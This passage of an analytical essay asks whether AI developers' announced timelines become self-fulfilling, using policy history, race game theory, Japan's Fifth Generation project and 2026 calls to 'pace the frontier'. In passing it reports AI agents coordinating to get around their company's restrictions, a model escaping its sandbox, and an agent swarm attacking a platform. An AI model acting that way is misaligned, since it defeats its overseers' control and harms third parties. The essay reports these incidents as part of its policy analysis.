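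The government's rejection of some proposals is weak evidence that officials did not believe the date. An official who expected powerful AI by early 2027 would have had a strong reason to keep advanced chips out of China, yet the government reversed its restriction on the H20. It also did less than Anthropic wanted to make developers disclose their safety tests. It took up the proposals that suited its existing programme of more energy and less regulation. The evidence is weak because someone could expect powerful AI soon and still think it better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

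The government also gave its own reasons for the policies. It justified new power plants by pointing out that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid grew quickly. Its argument about adoption concerned AI that already exists. It wrote that the bottleneck was how slowly large organisations used models, not necessarily whether models were available.

None of this rules out influence, since officials may borrow ideas from a detailed submission without saying so. Better evidence of influence would be a proposal that only Anthropic had made, a draft that changed after March, or an official's account like the one the Commission had to provide. Even then, the date might not be what mattered, because someone could support faster permits after reading Anthropic's electricity projections without forming any view about when AI will match Nobel Prize winners.

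The policies would move the date in different directions. Faster permits could bring powerful AI forward, whereas Anthropic wanted export controls because they would slow China's developers. Mandatory safety tests, which Anthropic said it would support if AI proved to pose critical risks, might slow American developers slightly.

The permits probably had little time to help, because the government published its plan about a year and a half before the end of Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" window, and large power plants usually take longer than that to build. The invented numbers in the investment example give a rough idea of how the permits might affect a later milestone. If the permits raised hardware growth from 3.8 to 4 times a year, a milestone three years away would arrive less than a month sooner.

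Anthropic's forecast may also have assumed that the government would adopt the policies the company was asking for. Anthropic warned that without enough electricity, American developers might have to postpone important research or move it abroad. If the forecast did assume government help, powerful AI might arrive on time partly because of government policy, but that would not show that the announced date had persuaded the government to act.

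### When urgency leads to restriction

Politicians who take developers' forecasts seriously may want to stop the developers. In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders used such forecasts to argue for halting data centre construction. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, job losses, electricity bills and several other matters. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for developers to carry on elsewhere.

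Sanders opened the bill with quotations. Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar work "within the next 12 to 18 months." Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected a revolution ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution. Suleyman's statement is the clearest example of an announced timeline, because it gives a date for a capability. Amodei's prediction is about jobs, though it implies that AI capable of doing the work will exist by then.

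Quoting a forecast does not show that it changed anyone's mind. Sanders might have proposed much the same bill without Suleyman's date, because he also seems concerned about wealth. He gave the personal fortunes of five of the people he named, and one of his conditions for lifting the moratorium is that AI companies share their wealth with the public. If so, he used the date symbolically, like the minister in the earlier example who wants new power stations anyway. The quotations could still persuade other senators who had no firm view.

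In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

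Anthropic's "powerful AI" would almost certainly fall under this ban, because a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. An effective ban before 2027 would have made Anthropic's forecast wrong. If lawmakers had passed it because they believed the forecast, the forecast would have been self-defeating.

But the sponsors did not use developers' timelines to justify the ban. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they relied mainly on recent events, above all an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. They also noted that developers admit they do not fully understand their technology. Finally, they accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead instead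 of keeping their promises to halt or delay development if their systems became too dangerous.

Casar did mention the speed of progress, but he was referring to the past four years, since the first version of ChatGPT. Employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill also based their arguments on danger. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, a forecast that does not address timing.

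Del Schlangen, a critic of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. If this is right, the case for the ban does not depend on a forecast. The Act is therefore poor evidence that announced dates provoke restriction, and the data centre bill is somewhat better. Neither bill meets the conditions for a self-fulfilling effect, because both would push the outcome away from what developers had announced.

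Neither bill has become law. Cappelletti gave the ban long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. But a restriction can matter even if it is unlikely, because its effect could be so large. In the investment example, hardware grows fourfold and effective compute tenfold each year. If a moratorium stopped hardware growth for one year and growth then resumed at the old rate, the delay would be

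log(4) / log(10) ≈ 0.6 years,

or about seven months. An announcement that raised the chance of such a moratorium by ten percentage points would cost the developer about three weeks on average. That is nearly as much as it would gain from the faster permits in the example above.

### Whether governments should rely on developers

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen thought she should not have relied on the executives without independent evidence. Shrishak warned that the Commission risked "proposing harmful policies, wasting public funds and being complicit in AI harms" by promoting the executives' claims. The usual reply is that developers know more than anyone else about what is coming. Von der Leyen made a version of this argument in September 2026 when she backed calls for a slower pace, saying that if the people who develop the technology are in favour of slowing down, "then we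 should be too" (Stanciuc 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*).

Ruschemeier, although a critic, agrees that the companies have "a significant knowledge advantage", because only a handful of them can afford to develop the largest models. She sees this as the problem, since university researchers struggle to compete and regulators therefore increasingly have to learn about AI from the companies they regulate. Both sides can be right, because the companies can be the best available source and still have an interest in what regulators do.

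The LessWrong post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* offered a more charitable reading of the budget speech, in which von der Leyen was moving towards shorter timelines because of what experts were saying rather than making her own prediction. That would be sensible for a politician, but it depends on which experts she listened to. Three executives who all profit from investment in AI are closer to one independent source than to three. The Commission could have asked researchers without such an interest and told its audience in May whose expectation it was repeating.

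The forecast now looks more accurate than the letter suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had its AI research intern, which at least approaches human reasoning. The scientists also complained that the executives' claims did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive. A forecaster's financial motive is a good reason to check the forecast, but not to assume that it is false. The scientists' criticism of how the Commission had arrived at its expectation was stronger.

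Another argument for listening to developers is that governments plan too late. In October 2026 a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists warned the EU's leaders in an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*, that whatever Europe does not secure in the next budget "will not exist before 2035." If a government can change course only every seven years, waiting for a capability to arrive may mean responding many years late. The group's main worry, though, was that Europe was falling behind its rivals, which is a reason to spend more whether powerful AI is two years away or ten.

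Slow planning also limits which measures a near date can justify. A government that expected human-like reasoning in 2026 could not have prepared for it with funding that starts in 2028. It would have needed measures that work within months, such as testing new models or drawing up emergency plans.

Testing would also make governments less dependent on what developers tell them. Anthropic recommended it, writing that the government needed to be able to produce its own evidence before deciding whether to make safety tests compulsory. It asked for classified computing facilities and staff with expertise in both AI and national security. With these, officials could check developers' descriptions of their current models and measure how quickly capabilities were improving. Unless companies also gave them access to unreleased results and spending plans, officials would still have to rely on what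 the companies said about these. The earliest dates may depend most on that information.

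## Whether announcing fast progress speeds up a race

In a race, each party goes faster because it expects the others to. An announcement of fast progress could therefore start a race between AI developers, or between countries, by changing what each expects of the others. It could also end a race if the other parties conclude that they have already lost.

### When expectations matter

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and holding back, which leaves time for safety work. The table shows what a developer gets in each case, using invented numbers that apply to both developers.

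| The developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both hold back, but a developer that holds back alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability, in one developer's opinion, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Holding back is the better choice only if p is at least two thirds.

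A developer that puts the chance of its rival holding back at 0.8 expects a payoff of 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. Then the rival announces that it will have an automated researcher in 18 months. The developer takes this as a sign that the rival will race and lowers its estimate to 0.5. Now it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. The rival responds by racing too, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have gotten if both had held back. This can happen even if the rival had intended to hold back and announced the date only to impress investors.

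Now suppose that racing against a developer that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better if the rival holds back (5 rather than 4) and also if the rival races (2 rather than 0), so both developers race with or without an announcement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, while the first version is a coordination game.

Much of the disagreement about race talk is over which of these games AI developers are playing. Different companies may be playing different games. A choice between only two speeds also leaves out that developers who are already racing could race harder after an announcement.

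### What rivals learn about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team has a capability set by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the probability of a disaster is one minus that team's safety level. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

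Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them generally make a disaster more likely. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

Two teams can be more likely to cause a disaster if they know both teams' capabilities than if they know neither. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows either capability, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes precautions only up to the size of its lead, because any more would let the other team overtake it. A leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which makes a disaster 90 percent likely, while a lead of 0.8 reduces the chance to 20 percent. The average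 lead is one third, so the average chance of a disaster is about 67 percent.

In this model, an announcement is most dangerous when it reveals that two developers are close together. If it reveals a large lead, the leader can be more careful than if it hadn't known about its lead. But the model assumes that what the teams know is accurate, whereas a real developer can exaggerate its progress. The model also gives no dates, and it treats capabilities as fixed, so a team can speed up only by neglecting safety, not by spending more.

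### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the incentives of two countries, such as the United States and China, that each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects the risks. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of a catastrophe.

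A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its expected reward by

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game and may either both accelerate or both keep to the baseline.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3, so that the gain is 1.6. If the cost is 1, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If the cost is 2.4, a country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same (1.6/2.4), as in the first game above.

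Announcements can affect more than one number in this model. A developer that promises enormous benefits to whoever is first makes A look larger. If A rises to 14, the gain becomes 2.4, and a country that also estimates the cost at 2.4 would keep to the baseline only if it were certain that the other would. A warning of danger has the opposite effect because it raises the perceived cost. If that cost doubles to 4.8 while A stays at 10, a country can keep to the baseline even if it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the other will.

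Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue over many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. In the simpler version, where each country sticks to one pace, they find that mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × (gain − c) < C − F.

Here C is what a country earns in a round without AGI if both keep to the baseline, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. An announcement that AGI is near lowers p, which makes restraint much harder to sustain. With a gain of 1.6 and a cost of 1, restraint has to earn a country at least 0.07 more per round than acceleration if p is 0.9, and at least 0.6 more if p is 0.5.

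The effect reverses if the cost is larger than the gain. With a cost of 2.4, restraint continues even if acceleration earns 0.09 more per round when p is 0.9, or 0.8 more when p is 0.5. The date alone does not determine whether someone who hears that AGI is two years away will hurry because of the prize or slow down because of the danger.

Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation that both countries in the model have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks. This matters a good deal for announcements, because an announcement can influence a rival only if the rival did not already know or believe its contents. The model also assumes that governments control the pace of development, although in the United States companies mostly do.

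### Announcing progress to discourage rivals

Some economists predict that news of a rival's progress will make others give up. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a small lead can make a follower drop out, if the follower cannot catch up without the leader noticing and speeding up. David Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008) explains why a leader might publish partial results even when they help its rivals. Publishing shows that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade a rival to leave.

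Announcing fast progress could slow a race by persuading a follower to quit. Suppose a follower must spend 20 to stay in a contest for a prize of 100. If it thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects to gain 10 and continues. The leader then announces a breakthrough, and the follower lowers its estimate to 10 percent. It now expects to lose 10, so it leaves. Without a competitor, the leader can slow down, and if its announcement named a date, the announcement may have helped make that date wrong.

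The leading AI developers do not fit this example well. The loser in a patent race gets nothing, whereas the second-best AI developer can still have many paying customers. Followers also overtake leaders. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game" by September 2026. Fudenberg and his co-authors found that competition stays vigorous when followers can leapfrog leaders. When Google fell behind in the summer of 2026 with a delayed model, its parent company raised its spending plans.

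Announcements of fast progress probably discourage companies that have not yet entered the race more than those already in it. A start-up that would need billions of dollars to train its first large model may well decide against it after hearing what OpenAI expects to have by 2028. Its absence would make little difference to when such systems arrive, because the companies that stay in do most of the work. An announcement could reduce the number of competitors and still make the remaining ones hurry.

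### Can talk of a race create one?

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is itself risky. People who think they are in a race have less patience for discussing what the technology is for or how to make it safe. Governments that hear such talk from abroad may also start to compete, creating a real race with more reason to neglect safety and a higher risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended that researchers describe AI as a shared effort that could benefit everyone.

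In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, although many people in American companies and politics by then assumed it was. He also argued that Americans who acted on this belief could push China into the contest they feared. Abraham and colleagues cite some support for his view of China, writing that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading AI throughout its economy.

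The usual reply is that the rivalry would exist without the talk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk partly reflected real competition for researchers and national leadership. China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to hurry. Karpf describes them as racing for market share and investors' cash, and companies in most growing industries compete for these without anyone calling it an arms race.

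The reply is convincing for companies, whose competition looks fairly close to a prisoner's dilemma, but less so for countries. A government that mainly wants its factories and hospitals to use AI has little to gain from reaching AGI a few months before anyone else, unless it believes that its rival will use AGI against it. Its behaviour would therefore depend on what it hears. Talk can also matter when companies are already competing, because politicians who believe there is a race with China are less willing to restrict those companies.

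Announcing a date ("We expect powerful AI in 2027") is different from talking about a race ("we must beat China"). The two are most likely to start a race when people combine them, because a date makes the contest urgent and a rival makes delay look dangerous. Anthropic combined them in its 2025 advice to the White House, which gave an early date alongside a request for tighter controls on chip exports.

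### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japanese officials and researchers announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines were meant to reason from large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language, using many processors in parallel to run fast enough. Foreigners took the plan seriously because Japan's car and electronics companies had recently taken markets from Western ones.

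Britain had sent a delegation to the conference, and in 1982 a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme in response to Japan's plan. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 and spent about £350 million of public and private money on chips, software and AI. Also in 1983, the United States started its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, in which they described Japan's plan as a challenge to the world and urged Americans to answer it.

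The case that the race was self-fulfilling is good but incomplete. People in Britain and the United States cited the Japanese plan when they asked for money, and those who feared an international contest in AI helped to start one. The link to the Japanese plan is strongest for Britain, whose programme grew directly out of the response to it. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman give a more mixed account of the American programme. Robert Kahn, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, already wanted a large expansion of computing research, and fear of Japan made it easier to sell to Congress. Without the Japanese announcement, the United States might have had a smaller programme, or the same one a little later.

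Japan did not build the machines it had promised. It spent about $400 million over the decade and built parallel computers that could run logic programs quickly. By 1992, cheap general-purpose computers had improved so much that few people wanted the specialized ones, and no machine could hold a conversation as the planners had hoped. Computers that could do so came about thirty years later and used neural networks instead of the logic programming Japan had chosen.

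Expecting a race can therefore cause one, even if the race doesn't produce the expected capability. Three governments spent more because they expected one another to, but unlike today's developers, they lacked a method that more money could improve. Japan's Fifth Generation project is better evidence of how governments react to an announcement than of what their spending achieves.

### Anthropic's warning of June 2026

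In 2026 developers announced fast progress while also asking for it to slow down. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. They gave no year, but reported that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark thought this overstated the gain in productivity.

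They also wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. Anthropic expected to use the option if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. They wrote that a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process for deciding what to do.

A developer in the first game would reason this way, because it prefers to hold back if others do but does not want to be the only one. Verification matters because it could raise p, the estimated chance that the rival holds back. Favaro and Clark considered verification harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, since a company can hide the training of a model more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

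The post also gave rivals a reason to hurry, because it showed how much Anthropic was gaining from using AI in its own research. A competitor could have concluded that it needed to automate its research as quickly as possible. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this kind of information makes a close race more dangerous.

Many people doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*), adding that Elon Musk would never slow down either. The magazine noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also linked the filing to the call to slow down and put the company's value at almost $1 trillion.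 Doubts about Anthropic's sincerity matter in the game because a promise to hold back raises p only if the rival believes it.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose posts Willison (2026) quotes, proposed a way for Anthropic to prove it was serious about a slowdown. The company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard did not want a slowdown himself, but he thought a leader that asked for one should accept this rule, and he complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. The rule would let rivals catch up, so it would stop the frontier from advancing only if each new leader also followed it. Its advantage is that a leader could start without waiting for a treaty.

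Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training that August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. This incident explains the pause better than Anthropic's warning, which was two months old by then.

### "We must pace the frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress more plainly than Anthropic had in June. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

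That last remark is a dated forecast that Amodei hoped would be self-defeating.

Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law would otherwise stand in the way.
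3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. He explained that "pacing" did not mean anyone would stop training models. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of 2023. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

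The order of the steps fits the game well. Evaluators inside each company could show rivals that it was holding back, which would raise p. The later agreements could change the payoffs. Suppose racing against a cautious rival yields 5. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race whatever they believe, so evaluators alone would not be enough. If a law then imposes a fine of 2 for racing, racing yields 3 against a rival that holds back and 0 against one that races. Holding back yields 4 and 0, so it is never the worse choice.

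*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI, too, would admit outside evaluators. Musk, whose company sells data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right." According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the new emphasis on safety would have a downside but thought keeping people's confidence was worth it.

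Others thought Anthropic wanted to protect its position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate economic and technological power in his own company, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader can benefit from a joint slowdown because its lead lasts longer, but a company that was behind would also want one, to gain time to catch up. Almost any developer that asks for a slowdown will therefore look self-interested, and its rivals can judge it better by what it gives up.

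### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump answered on 13 September that "Whoever wins AI wins", and that the United States was leading by a lot (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying* (2026)). In the RAND model's terms, he was claiming that A is far larger than B, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. The next day he wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026)). Vice President Vance was more open to regulation, but said that companies begging for it felt to him "like a bit of a Trojan horse."

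Trump used the contest with China to reject restraint, which is a good example of the race talk that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about. His answer is poor evidence that Amodei's warning made the government speed up, because he had long opposed new rules for AI and, by his own account, had said the same thing from the beginning. He was also rather isolated. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found that his wish to leave AI alone contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. If Xi was willing to accept some limits, the two countries may have been closer to a coordination game than Trump believed.

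On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

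*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Jensen Huang of Nvidia, sitting beside Trump, denied that trust and innovation were in conflict. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. But Altman postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

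### What the companies did next

Anthropic made its most concrete commitments on 30 November, when it delayed the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no particular security incident had caused the delay.

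Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. This is a very short version of the rule Howard proposed in June. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that the wait could become longer over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

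The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer grossly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Claude might need six more generations to get from the start of full self-improvement to a decisive level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. That is an upper limit on the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

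The six-week delay may also hold back the field by less than six weeks. If Anthropic's closest rival is four weeks behind and keeps going, the rival reaches the next level of capability first, and the world gets there only four weeks later. If the rival is level with Anthropic, the delay affects which company gets there first but doesn't change the date. The field is held back by the full six weeks only if rivals are at least that far behind or slow down as well.

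On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders also asked for limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase. Unlike Anthropic's delay, the proposal was meant for all AI companies. Altman had described to his staff three ideas that the industry was discussing, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

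### Did the warnings slow anyone down?

The warnings probably slowed Anthropic slightly. Amodei had publicly said that slowing down was necessary, and critics had spent eleven weeks asking what his own company would give up. That pressure would have been much weaker if he had kept his opinion private. When Anthropic delayed its next model, he presented the waiting period as a demonstration of principles he had argued for in public. The essays were not necessarily the cause, since a company that believed in the dangers could have delayed the model without publishing anything.

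The clearest effect of Amodei's essay on OpenAI is Altman's promise, made in direct response, to admit outside evaluators. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, though they could make later limits easier to trust. The pause that did slow OpenAI came before the essay.

Musk's support required little sacrifice from him, since the accord he later signed let each company set its own pace. The American government did not slow anyone down either. Amodei may have influenced the accord, since its outside auditors resemble his evaluators, but security incidents over the summer had already given the White House a reason to act.

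There is less evidence that the warnings sped anyone up. Companies kept releasing products and raising money after September, but they had been doing so before. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, profit, Trump's opposition and China as the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and none of these began with the warnings. A warning would most plausibly speed up a rival by convincing it that automated research works. Favaro and Clark's figures could have done that in June, but OpenAI had been publicly working towards an automated researcher since the previous autumn, so it needed little convincing.

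The success of the companies that issue the warnings may speed up a race more than the warnings do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but defends Anthropic's position as a way to pull other companies towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and that a company in second place could still set an example. Amodei agrees that it could, though he thinks the example would be less influential.

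If Mowshowitz is right, a developer's announcements add little to the pressure its models already put on rivals. A competitor that loses customers to Claude has to respond whether or not Anthropic names a date. The same would apply to announcements of restraint. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's price is weak evidence of investors' views, but it suggests that a leading developer could hold back for longer than six weeks without losing their support.

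## Whether the announcements can be neutral forecasts

A developer can answer its critics by saying that it only reported what it expected, and that investors, officials and rivals decided for themselves how to react. Whether this defence works depends on what "neutral forecast" means, and people use the term in at least three ways.

### What "neutral" can mean

A forecast is disinterested if the forecaster based it on the evidence and would have given the same date if they had nothing to gain. It is inert if publishing it does not affect the outcome. It is impartial if it favours no party or policy.

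Suppose a water engineer forecasts from good data that a city will run short of water next summer. Her forecast is impartial, but it will still affect the supply because residents who hear it will save water. If one party on the city council has long wanted a new reservoir, the forecast will also help that party, whatever the engineer thinks of reservoirs.

Developers mostly defend their announcements as disinterested. Amodei writes that people close to the technology should tell the truth about it. Altman also appeals to honesty when he argues that the public has an interest in knowing OpenAI's dates. He can hardly mean that the dates have no effect, since people want to know them mainly to act on them. When the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen mentioned the profit motive, they were denying that the executives were disinterested.

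Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts of AGI as inputs into a system that responds to expectations, and "not neutral observations of an external reality". This applies to a university survey as well as a company's announcement, so it does not accuse anyone of bias. An executive therefore does not rebut it by saying that he sincerely believes his date.

The online essay *AGI Hype* disputes that the industry's forecasts are impartial. It describes them as a marketing strategy and fundraising tool, and argues that they also distract policymakers from copyright, algorithmic transparency and the concentration of power.

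### An argument against neutrality

The critics' complaints can be combined into one argument:

1. The announcement affects the outcome it forecasts.
2. The developer gains from that effect.
3. The developer can foresee the effect.
4. A statement with these features is not a neutral forecast.

Announcements probably affect the outcome, but only weakly, which makes it less serious that they are not neutral forecasts. The best objection to even this weak claim is that the effect may be too small to matter. Through investment, an announcement probably shifts a milestone three years away by a few months, and the shift could be close to zero. An astronomer's body exerts a gravitational pull on the comet she is watching, but nobody doubts her forecast for that reason. A shift of a few months matters more than that, especially to people who need the time to prepare.

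It is less clear that developers gain. An early date can attract restrictions as well as money, as when Sanders quoted Suleyman's forecast in a bill to halt data centre construction. Developers can also have reasons to make progress sound slow. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. The evaluation organisation METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

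Anthropic may have had an interest in the lower figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. To correct for a developer's interests, a reader therefore has to know whether those interests favored a higher or lower figure at the time.

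Developers can also gain from an announcement that does not affect the outcome. *AGI Hype* compares four cases, in which policymakers prepare for either AGI or narrower AI, and AGI either arrives or does not. The industry does best if governments prepare for AGI and it never comes, because companies can then sell ordinary AI under loose rules. That gain depends on the forecast being wrong, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast makes the announced outcome more likely. Calling announcements empty hype is therefore a different accusation from calling them self-fulfilling, though the two often appear in the same article.

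A developer can know that people will react to an announced date, even though nobody has measured the feedback strength and an early date could either bring in investors or provoke a moratorium. Anthropic, at least, considers how its disclosures affect other developers' pace. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material was presumably technical details rather than dates, but a company that checks whether a paragraph will speed up its rivals should be able to foresee that an announced date might do the same.

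The last premise is the weakest because its truth depends on what "neutral" means. The premise is trivially true if "neutral" means having no effect, in which case the developer's gains and foresight add nothing, but it is false if "neutral" means disinterested. For example, a geologist who owns shares in an oil company can honestly report that the company has found oil, knowing that the report will make her richer.

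The exception is when two different dates would each come true if announced, as in the data-centre example. Even an honest developer then cannot choose between them on the evidence alone and needs some other reason.

### Central banks and pandemic models

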